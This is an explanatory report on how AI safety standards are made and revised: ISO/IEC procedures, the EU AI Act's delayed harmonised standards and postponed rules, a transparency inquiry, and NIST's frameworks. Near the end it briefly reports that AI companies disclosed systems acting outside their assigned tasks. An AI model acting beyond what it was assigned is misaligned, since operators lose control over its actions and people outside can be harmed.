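# How AI safety standards are revised under liability pressure and incomplete evidence

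## How AI safety standards are drafted, revised and withdrawn

AI safety standards are published documents that set out agreed ways of building, testing or managing AI systems so that they cause less harm. Companies mostly follow them by choice, but Hurwitz and Lu (2026) point out in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that a voluntary standard can become compulsory in effect when a law, contract, public buyer or insurer requires it. Frameworks and codes of practice serve a similar purpose in a looser form. "Guidance" here refers to all of these.

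Hurwitz and Lu think standards are appearing earlier in AI than they did in older industries, where standards mostly gained legal weight after years of use had shown engineers what broke and whom it hurt. AI engineers don't yet have settled practices or a record of accidents to learn from. Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that their view of the historical pattern is an untested intuition. If they are right, the people who draft AI standards have to decide what counts as safe practice despite large evidence gaps, meaning missing data on how likely or severe a harm is, or on whether a safeguard reduces it.

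### Who writes the guidance, and in what forms

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are federations of national standards bodies. JTC 1 is their joint committee for information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for AI. Countries vote through their national bodies, such as DIN in Germany or ANSI in the United States. A country that joins as a "P-member" agrees to take part and vote, while an "O-member" mainly observes.

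CEN and CENELEC do the equivalent work for Europe. They can adopt an ISO/IEC text or write their own, including harmonised standards, which they write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The law presumes that anyone who follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements it covers. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes voluntary AI guidance. Private bodies such as IEEE (an association of engineers), UL (a product-safety organisation) and SAE (which specialises in vehicles) write their own standards. Marchant (2025), in *Swords and Shields*, notes that US law directs federal agencies to use such consensus standards in place of their own wherever that is lawful and practical, so a regulator may end up relying on a private committee's text.

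Volunteers from companies, universities and government do most of the drafting. Verbruggen (2019), in *Tort liability for standards development in the United States and European Union*, stresses that their choices can have large financial consequences. A new specification may force one firm to redesign its product and leave a rival unaffected, which gives both firms a reason to influence the text. Marchant, who chairs an IEEE working group on AI governance, acknowledges the complaint that industry majorities produce lenient standards. He replies that committees also draw on academics, think tanks and non-governmental organisations, but their participation doesn't settle whose views prevail.

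One kind of standard, the *management-system standard*, sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. The leading AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI systems, and requires them to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, assess the impact of their systems, audit themselves and correct what they find wrong. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, and DIN (2026) lists a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with requirements for the auditors. A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for finding and handling risks, but much weaker evidence that any particular chatbot is safe.

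A *technical standard* covers a technology's vocabulary, design, testing or required performance. ISO/IEC 22989, for instance, defines AI terms, and ISO 21448 covers dangers that a vehicle's automated functions can create even when no component has failed. A *framework*, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, organises goals and suggested actions for users to choose from. A *code of practice*, such as the EU's for general-purpose AI models, is a set of commitments that companies sign, often to show how they will meet a law.

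Hurwitz and Lu observe that frameworks and management-system standards for AI are multiplying faster than stable engineering norms. This is roughly what one would expect when evidence is limited, because a committee can agree that companies must assess a risk without knowing how large it is, but to set a pass mark for a safety test it needs some idea of what the test predicts.

### From proposal to publication

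The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) set out the procedure. The latest edition, which has applied since 5 October 2026, is the first to give both organisations a single rulebook. A project normally passes through six stages.

| Stage | Document | How it advances | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the P-members voting approve, and four or five of them commit experts | 12-week ballot, or 8 |
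| Preparatory | Working draft | A working group of experts reaches consensus | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | Members comment, and the chair judges whether consensus exists | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | All national bodies vote | 12-week ballot |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | All national bodies vote again | 6-week ballot |
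| Publication | International Standard | Staff correct errors and publish | 6 weeks |

Committees can use an optional preliminary stage to study technologies that are too immature for a standard, but they lose the project if they make no proposal within 24 months.

In this system, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition counts as sustained. They must try to resolve it, but under the Directives such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The chair can skip the committee stage if the working group's experts already agree.

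At the enquiry and approval stages, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 for and 9 against. The draft clears the two-thirds threshold with 70% support, but if nobody else votes, it fails because 30% of the votes are negative. If ten other countries vote in favour, the negative share drops to 22.5% and the draft passes.

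Committees cannot make technical changes to a draft during the final vote, and ISO and IEC keep any comments for the next review. If a new hazard comes to light during the last six weeks, national bodies can only reject the whole draft or let it through unchanged. A P-member that believes a decision harms safety can appeal within eight weeks, but an appeal over a draft must raise a question of principle or a threat to the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote.

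A project must reach the approval stage within 36 months, or the central office cancels it. An International Standard can receive one extension of up to 12 months. In a circular to its committees, ISO (2026) presented this as a single, stricter timetable that replaces several older development tracks. The ballots and the comment period take 38 weeks at their default lengths, and drafting and answering comments take most of the remaining time.

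### Faster documents and partial changes

A committee that is short of time or evidence can publish something less than a full standard. A *Technical Specification* is for a subject that is still developing. It can contain requirements, and it needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting in an eight-week ballot. A *Publicly Available Specification* is for an urgent market need and requires only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot. It lasts at most six years and may not conflict with an existing International Standard. A *Technical Report* also needs only a simple majority, but it can contain only information, with nothing that resembles a requirement. ISO and IEC can also adopt a suitable outside document through a process that replaced their old fast-track procedure in October. CEN and CENELEC, facing a deadline in EU law, used their own emergency procedure.

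None of these routes offers a quick way to change a safety requirement in an existing standard. A committee needs an *amendment*, a partial revision that opens only the affected passages to comment but goes through the same drafting, enquiry and approval stages as a new standard. Even if the chair skips the committee stage and the enquiry ballot produces no technical changes, the vote and publication take around 18 weeks after drafting is finished. *Corrections* are quicker, but committees may use them only to fix accidental errors and ambiguities, and expressly not to update outdated information. The new rules also provide for *clarifications*, which a working group should supply within four weeks, but these cannot change what the standard requires.

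ISO and IEC allow two amendments to a document, and a third requires a new edition. The AI vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, dates from July 2022 and is already close to that limit, because DIN lists a second amendment with work starting in October 2025. Changes to one standard don't automatically apply to others that cite it. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its terms from the 2022 edition of 22989, and under its rule on dated references only the cited edition applies, so new definitions will apply to 42001 only when SC 42 changes that standard.

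### Review, confirmation and withdrawal

Published ISO standards undergo systematic review, a scheduled vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw them. The OECD's *ISO Systematic Review (SR)* describes the long-standing system, in which ISO automatically sends its members a ballot if a committee has taken no action on a standard after five years. The ballot includes questions about how members' countries use the standard. According to ANSI's *ISO Systematic Review Ballots*, Technical Specifications and Publicly Available Specifications go to ballot after three years, and a participating member (P-member) that ignores even one ballot risks demotion to observer.

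From 1 May 2027, "stability dates" will replace that system. The committee will choose a year for each document and must review the document before that year ends. National bodies will get notice at the start of the year and can pass on feedback from users. The committee can then confirm the text unchanged, start a revision or amendment, or withdraw it. If the committee votes on a withdrawal by correspondence, the ballot must stay open for at least six weeks.

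The change gives committees more discretion over when to review a standard. A first edition's stability date can be no more than five years away, and the committee can bring the date forward or begin a revision whenever it considers one necessary. But each confirmation can set the next date as much as 12 years ahead. That is harmless for a standard on screw threads, but it means a single decision to leave an AI standard unchanged could hold for more than a decade unless somebody on the committee pushed for an earlier review. The review clause doesn't tie reviews to accidents, lawsuits or new incident data, so these matter only when a national body or the committee chooses to act on them.

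Unlike standards bodies that vote, NIST decides for itself what goes into the final text, typically after asking for public input, publishing drafts, and holding workshops. It first asked for input on its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021 and released version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST can revise a document faster because it doesn't need a two-thirds majority, but it is part of the Department of Commerce, so a president who wants different guidance can order it.

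### ISO/IEC 42001 from start to review

ISO/IEC 42001 probably took about 40 months to go through the full ISO procedure. The project was due on 26 August 2023, which implies that work formally began in late August 2020 if ISO set the due date using a 36-month schedule. ISO/IEC dated the final draft 22 September 2023 and published the standard on 18 December 2023, nearly four months late. OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 while the committee was working.

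The 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001 is still current. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001 (2026), on 18 March 2026, and the German edition that DIN lists for August 2026 uses the same text. Its review is due in December 2028 under the old five-year rule, and the new rule sets the end of 2028 as the latest possible stability date for a first edition from 2023. If SC 42 waits until then and chooses a revision, the project could take until late 2031 to reach the approval stage, with publication in 2032. SC 42 could also start sooner.

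AI developers work on a shorter cycle than standards bodies. Anthropic, for example, released Claude 3 in March 2024 and Claude 4 in May 2025, 14 months apart. ISO/IEC 42001 took nearly three times as long to write. About 100 months separate the probable start of the project from the latest date for the standard's first review, which is about seven times the gap between the two Claude releases.

How quickly a standard becomes outdated depends on its type. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations and largely lets them decide which risks their current systems pose, so a company can follow the 2023 text and still reassess every new model it adopts. A technical standard that named specific tests or thresholds would become outdated much faster, because a new model might easily pass the old tests and still be dangerous in ways they did not measure.

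### Where liability comes in

The courts affect the work of standards bodies. If a clinic uses an AI tool to sort incoming patients, and the tool sends home a man who is having a heart attack, his family might sue the developer for *negligence*, which is a failure to take reasonable care. They would have to show that the developer owed him a *duty of care*, the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person or group, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused his injury. Much of the argument would be about what a careful developer would have done, for instance whether it would have tested the tool on patients like him.

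The family might also rely on *product liability*, the rules that make manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. Under strict product liability, a developer can be liable for a defective product even if it took care in making it. Verbruggen notes that the availability of strict liability depends on the kind of defect and the kind of harm, among other things. The developer may pay a premium for *liability insurance*, which covers such claims and usually the cost of defending them. The policy may contain *exclusions*, clauses that rule out cover for certain types of loss.

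Any of the parties involved can put pressure on a standard, most obviously the company that follows it or says it does. Verbruggen explains that legal claims are usually brought against such companies because a standard injures nobody until a manufacturer or seller uses it. Courts seldom treat compliance as conclusive, but either side can use a standard as evidence, so a company has reason to care whether a committee writes "shall" or "should". A firm requirement may help the company's defence if the company meets it, but helps the other side if it does not.

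A standards body can also be held liable. An injured person may sue it because the manufacturer is insolvent, because the body is well insured, or because they believe a bad standard caused the harm. Such a claim is harder to win, since the claimant has to link the drafting of a document to an injury caused by someone else's product. Verbruggen found that most of the litigation concerned product standards and very little concerned management-system standards. A body that writes AI management standards therefore has few precedents for judging its own legal risk.

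Insurers are the third group that shapes AI safety standards. They pay for their customers' insured losses, and they have to set premiums before anyone has much data on how often AI systems cause those losses. They can require companies to follow a standard as a condition of cover, which makes a voluntary standard hard to avoid. They can also exclude AI losses altogether. Commercial liability policies commonly run for a year, so an insurer can often change its terms at the next renewal, while an ISO committee may still be collecting comments on its first draft.

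## European standards for high-risk AI: late drafts and a postponed law

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, depends on standards that did not exist when legislators passed it. Its strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Some are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys and medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The *provider* of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. The Act relies on harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC for the technical detail.

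The two bodies had a deadline in 2025. The first standard gained legal effect in October 2026. By then the EU had postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late.

### What a company gains by following a harmonised standard

Article 17 of the Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. If the company follows a harmonised standard on quality management, the authorities must presume that it meets Article 17. The European Commission explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that thinks the company falls short has to show it. The company may use another method, but then it has to justify that method.

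The standards are optional in theory. But Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has observed that following a harmonised standard can be the only practical way for a company to demonstrate compliance. She made the point in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry into the AI standards.

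The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that a standard addresses, and each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. Following a quality management standard helps the company meet Article 17, but it does not establish that the software treats older applicants as well as younger ones. Claims for compensation under EU product liability law follow separate rules.

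The presumption of conformity begins not when CEN and CENELEC publish a standard but when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Until then, a company that follows the standard exactly gains no legal protection under the Act.

Before citing a standard, the Commission reviews it against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It described the main criteria in its reply to the Ombudsman. The standard's requirements must be consistent with the legislation, without interpreting it or repeating it unsuitably, and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Tests must be reproducible and show objectively whether a product complies. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. This last criterion fits awkwardly with quality management, which concerns the company, although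 the Act itself regulates how the company works.

The Commission also has to judge whether a standard guarantees the level of protection the law requires. It can compare the standard's text with the Act, but there is no record yet of what happens when companies follow these standards.

The Commission has used outside consultants for this review under many other product laws, and standards often failed it or needed more work. For AI, it decided to use its own staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre. Seven officials also attend the drafting committee as observers, including five from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They can explain the law and warn of problems, but they have no vote and do not draft.

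Court rulings explain some of this care. In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case that arose from a dispute over building materials, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must monitor the work on harmonised standards in detail. The Commission afterwards revised its template for requesting standards, wrote guidance for the officials who check them, and moved citations from the Official Journal's series for communications to its series for legislation. It says it keeps improving its reviews to avoid legal challenges. The Commission takes a formal decision each time it cites a standard and may have to defend that decision in court, so the threat of litigation affects these standards well before anyone has a claim against an AI company.

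Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### The request of May 2023 and the missed deadline

CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. On 22 May 2023 the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, which was then still a proposal.

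The request covers ten areas. Eight concern mainly the AI system: risk management, data quality, record keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are quality management for providers and conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements.

The Commission wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. That would have left about 15 months for it to review them, and for companies to adopt them, before most of the high-risk rules applied on 2 August 2026. The timetable was optimistic, since JTC 21 had 23 months for the whole set, whereas ISO gives a single standard 36 months to reach its approval stage. Legislators were also still negotiating the Act for the first year of the committee's work, so the requirements could still change. The Commission replaced its original request with an amended one,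 based on the final law, only in 2025.

In February 2025, about two months before the deadline, a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. According to the European Commission, the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards related to one another, and their structure and scope. These are problems with the basic design of the set, which a committee cannot usually fix in a final round of editing, and JTC 21 missed the deadline.

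### Why the drafts were late

The size of the committee probably contributed to the delay. CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has brought together the widest range of participants yet in European AI standardisation, including large and small companies, academics, non-governmental organisations and trade unions. They present this as an achievement, and in many ways it is, but a wider membership also brings more objections for a consensus-based committee to resolve. A trade union and a software company may both want a standard on human oversight and still disagree about whether a recruiter must be able to overrule the software or merely see its score.

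These standards were also harder to write than normal product standards because the request called for them to reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The European Ombudsman pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would therefore have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk systems. Engineers can measure how much force it takes to pull a small part off a toy and relate the result to the danger of choking. They can also measure how often hiring software rejects women and men, but they cannot determine by measurement how large a difference is acceptable or who should decide.

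The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management-system standard, and found it unsuitable for Article 17. Adopting it would have been a shortcut, since it came out well before the deadline. But the Commission said that the standard and the Act understand "risk" in fundamentally different ways and that their management systems have different overall objectives.

The Act defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. ISO's management standards define risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. If the applicant-ranking software unfairly rejects a few hundred people who never find out why, the company may see little danger to its objectives, since few of them will complain. The Act measures risk by the harm to the applicants. A company could take that harm seriously in the impact assessment that ISO/IEC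 42001 requires, but the Commission wanted a standard built around the legal requirements from the start.

CEN and CENELEC also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, so companies in Europe now have two similar-sounding documents on AI management. Only the one that JTC 21 wrote for the AI Act gives them a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

It is hard to say how much each of these causes mattered, because the explanations come mostly from organisations that share responsibility for the timetable and nobody has published an estimate of how many months of delay any one cause added. The faults the Commission found in February 2025 are the most direct evidence because they concern the drafts themselves. They suggest that the committee had trouble dividing ten connected subjects among separate documents and deciding how specific each one should be.

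Missing accident data may also be part of the problem with detail, though these explanations do not include it. For many high-risk uses, nobody knows much about which test results are associated with harm in practice.

### The emergency measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on a way to finish the standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two departures from normal practice.

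The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working group responsible for each draft would get it back only once it was finished, "for information and final comments". The draft would then go to the Enquiry, the public consultation and vote run through the national standards bodies.

A European standard normally goes through an Enquiry and then a separate Formal Vote, and the committee can use the time between them to respond to comments. Under the emergency measures, a draft that does well enough at the Enquiry is published without a Formal Vote. JTC 21 will leave any comments from the Enquiry for the next version, which it is to start preparing as soon as the first one is published.

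Both changes reduce the influence of experts outside the small group. They can still comment, but only after the group has settled most of the wording and has little time to reopen it. The public loses even more influence. Suppose a disability organisation points out during the Enquiry that a proposed test for hiring software would miss discrimination against blind applicants. Under the normal procedure, the committee could correct the test before the Formal Vote. Under the emergency procedure, CEN and CENELEC would publish the draft with the known flaw if the national bodies had approved it. If the Commission then cited the standard, companies that used the flawed test would receive a presumption of conformity.

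CEN and CENELEC reply that the process remains open. Every draft still goes to its working group, and all national members and stakeholders can take part in the Enquiry. They describe the measures as exceptional and temporary, and say they consulted the EU institutions and organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests.

Their defence has some merit, because delay also causes harm. A small company with no legal department needs a standard more than a large company does, and would have to interpret the Act alone if the standards came too late. Long projects are also hard on the groups that the normal procedure is meant to include. The Commission's evaluation of the European system found that the length of the process and the cost of taking part were among the main obstacles for these groups.

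The promise of a prompt next version is less reassuring. JTC 21 can start on it immediately, but the same experts will be trying to finish the other late standards, and CEN and CENELEC gave no date for answering the postponed comments.

The boards were aiming to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026, but the first high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August of that year. Even if the boards met their target, companies would have to comply without the standards unless the EU changed the law.

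### Postponing the high-risk rules

The European Commission proposed changing the law in November 2025, about five weeks after the boards met. The proposal, part of a package of amendments called the "Digital Omnibus" meant to simplify EU digital legislation, would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The rules for listed uses such as hiring would have applied six months after the Commission decided that companies had adequate support, and the rules for AI in regulated products 12 months after. The proposal also set final dates when the rules would take effect even without that decision.

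Parliament and the member states dropped the link to the standards and kept the final dates.

| High-risk systems | Start date in the original Act | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission finds support adequate, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after that finding, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

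The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. In its opening recitals, legislators wrote that the late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also blamed member states' delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. The late standards from CEN and CENELEC were therefore only part of the reason for the postponement, and finishing them on time might not have prevented it.

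The Commission's version was based on the sensible idea that companies should not have to meet requirements before they had practical guidance on how to do so. But it would have left companies unsure when the requirements would apply, and it would have let the pace of a private committee influence when a public law began to protect people. Companies that wanted more time would have had a reason to prolong the committee's debates. The final dates limited how much they could gain by doing so, and the Commission could have accepted other kinds of support, such as its own guidelines.

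Fixed dates remove that incentive and let companies plan, but they also prevent the rules from starting early if the standards arrive early. This may make little difference. Under the Commission's plan, the rules on listed uses could have begun before December 2027 only if the Commission had declared the support adequate before June 2027, and so far very few standards are ready. If important standards are still missing in December 2027, the rules will apply without them unless legislators postpone the rules again.

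For people affected by these systems, the delay can last longer than the 16 months in the table. Mondaq's legal update *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act covers operators of high-risk systems in service before the start date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. If an employer starts using the applicant-ranking software in November 2027 and its design never changes much, the high-risk rules may never apply to that employer. Under the original timetable, they would have applied from the first day. Legislators wrote that they wanted to simplify the Act without reducing the level of protection, but the postponement does reduce it for systems that enter service between the old and new dates.

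The Omnibus also excludes AI built into machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). It narrows which AI systems count as safety components of a product, too. A system now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and features for convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not count. JTC 21 therefore had to deal with another change in the law while trying to finish its drafts.

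If the harmonised standards fail altogether, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission replace them with "common specifications", technical rules that it writes itself. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do this, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would give the Commission control over the timetable and the text. But it would have to make the technical choices itself and settle the same questions about acceptable risk that have slowed JTC 21, without the committee's industrial expertise.

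### EN 18286, the first standard to arrive

EN 18286:2026, on quality management for providers of AI systems, was the first standard to be completed. It was ready for its Enquiry within weeks of the October 2025 meeting, so it was probably not one of the six most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication at the end of July 2026.

EN 18286 applies in every sector and covers how a provider governs its work on AI, controls each stage of a system's life and documents what it has done. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduced it with the words "This standard changes everything", a strong claim for a document about one article of the Act. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, also praised the standard, predicting in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it would strengthen safeguards against unsafe, unfair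 or misleading AI. ANEC's experts had helped to write the standard, so its praise is informed but not independent.

When the old start date of 2 August 2026 passed, EN 18286 existed but gave no presumption of conformity, because the Commission had not yet cited it. If legislators had not postponed the rules, providers would have had to comply without any cited standard. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, dates the citation's legal effect to 14 October 2026, less than three months after CEN and CENELEC announced the standard's publication. That is quick compared with the rest of this case, and it lends some support to the Commission's argument that sending officials to committee meetings catches problems early.

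The European process took nearly 41 months from the request of May 2023 to the citation of one management standard, about as long as ISO/IEC 42001 probably took from start to publication. The original deadline had given JTC 21 little more than half that time to produce the whole set of standards.

A management standard was finished first, which matches the pattern Hurwitz and Lu saw across AI guidance, though one case is weak evidence for a general rule. The standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity have to deal more directly with questions such as how accurate a medical system must be, or how resistant to attack.

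EN 18286 appears to be the only requested standard that the Commission has cited so far. The law firm Arthur Cox still described it as the first, and mentioned no other, in *Horizon Scanner* (2026), published on 2 December. If so, one of the ten requested areas has a standard with legal effect. CEN and CENELEC aim to complete the late drafts by the end of December 2026. Any standard they publish by then will still need the Commission's review, and providers will need time to change their systems before December 2027.

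The maker of the applicant-ranking software can therefore rely on the presumption for the way it runs its business, but it has to find its own evidence that its data are good enough and that its software is accurate and secure.

### The complaint about secrecy

While JTC 21 was drafting, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, was trying to find out who the committee's members were. The public can't see the list of participants or the minutes of meetings. The code of conduct of CEN and CENELEC forbids participants to reveal who said what, or whom another participant works for, without consent. The committee's inclusiveness group created a newsletter to keep outsiders informed, but it is also limited in what it can share. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), edited by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC),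 says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details.

The group first took its concerns to the Commission. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission wrote that transparency was a key principle of standardisation and part of the code of conduct. It also wrote that it was not responsible for the content standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In July 2025 the group complained to the Ombudsman.

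It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public should be able to see how they are made. It called on the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It also said that a few large companies dominated the work. This matters because a company that helps write a harmonised standard helps decide what it will later have to do to be presumed compliant.

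Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025, noting that the European Commission's denial of responsibility was hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings. The Commission changed its emphasis in its reply of February 2026. It accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and described its observers, its interim review and its checks before citation. It still maintained that the technical content was a matter for CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

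In 2024, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission defended secrecy by arguing that the ruling did not extend to drafts, minutes or lists of members, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It also argued that disclosing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards.

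This position is legally coherent, but it gives the public access when it can no longer influence the result. The Commission pointed out that anyone can review a draft and comment during the public Enquiry, but four months earlier CEN and CENELEC had decided that comments on a successful draft could wait for the next version. National bodies can still reject a draft at the Enquiry, but outsiders now have much less chance of improving one.

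The two sides also disagreed about who sits on the committee. Citing a questionnaire that the inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025, the Commission said that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. It had no official statistics, and the online platform it could consult showed only which national body had appointed an expert. The figure therefore depends on how experts described themselves, and "independent" could cover a consultant with corporate clients. Without the list of affiliations, outsiders can't check the Commission's claim or the complainant's charge of corporate dominance.

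There is better evidence that other interests take part in the work, though taking part does not guarantee influence. The EU pays a combined average of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in all areas of standardisation. One of them, Small Business Standards, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. ECOS, the environmental organisation, seems mostly to observe.

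Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude employees of AI providers and, with them, much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good argument against barring people with a conflict but a weak one against naming them, because an employee of a large AI company could keep her seat while the public knew who employed her. On publishing names, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

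By spring 2026 the inquiry had narrowed to transparency. In a letter of 30 April, included in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and what it did to make the committee inclusive. She still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open. She also noted that the Court had not decided whether an overriding public interest might apply to minutes and lists of participants, although the Commission had treated the question as closed.

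The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026, six weeks after the first standard took legal effect. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards meaningfully before approving them, and was working to increase civil society participation. But she stressed that procedures for designing measures with such a large role in EU law should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to push standards bodies towards more openness, and made a series of suggestions.

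The Ombudsman's findings do not bind the Commission, and her mandate does not extend to CEN and CENELEC. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. Parliament and the member states could use it to require standards bodies to publish minutes and affiliations, though JTC 21 may well have finished most of its current drafts before that requirement took effect.

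## NIST guidance: a revision ordered by the White House and practices issued after incidents

NIST, unlike CEN and CENELEC, takes orders from a government. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove several named topics from the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's main AI guidance, and to help organisations prepare for incidents involving AI.

NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework since then. In October 2026 it helped issue guidance on one kind of incident, after AI companies disclosed that summer that their systems had acted outside their assigned tasks.

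### The framework of January 2023

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023, 18 months after its first request for public input. In between, it circulated a concept paper in December 2021, published drafts in March and August 2022, and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations.

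The framework divides risk management into four functions: *Govern*, *Map*, *Measure* and *Manage*. Suppose a clinic wants an AI tool to sort incoming patients. Under Govern, the clinic decides who is responsible for the tool and who can switch it off. Under Map, it works out which patients the tool will affect and how it could harm them. Under Measure, it tests the tool, for example by checking how often the tool misses urgent cases. Under Manage, it decides which problems to fix first and whether to use the tool at all.

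NIST did not say how much risk is acceptable, so two clinics can both follow the framework and accept very different rates of missed heart attacks.

NIST expected to change the text eventually. It adopted a numbering system that separates major revisions from minor ones, and planned a formal review, with input from the AI community, by 2028.

### The Generative AI Profile and its evidence rule

ChatGPT came out only two months before version 1.0. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST 270 days to write a companion document on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. NIST calls this kind of document a *profile* because it adapts the general framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST released a draft in the spring of 2024 and the final Generative AI Profile on 26 July, the deadline.

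The Profile offers more than 200 suggested actions for 12 categories of risk (Miller, 2024, *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*). The categories include false statements that a model presents as fact, help with chemical or biological weapons, loss of privacy, harmful bias, environmental impacts and "information integrity", which concerns false and misleading content.

NIST defined risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. For speculative harms, developers may know neither. NIST wrote that such risks were hard to estimate because outsiders could see little of the training data and because of "the generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety today". It therefore concentrated on risks for which empirical evidence already existed.

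This was a reasonable way to write a document in under nine months, and it kept NIST from recommending safeguards against dangers that nobody could yet describe well. But evidence accumulates only where a harm has already happened or somebody has looked for it, and none exists yet for future models. None of the 12 categories is devoted to AI agents that act outside their instructions. NIST had few such cases to learn from in 2024, and by the time it had more, some had already affected outsiders.

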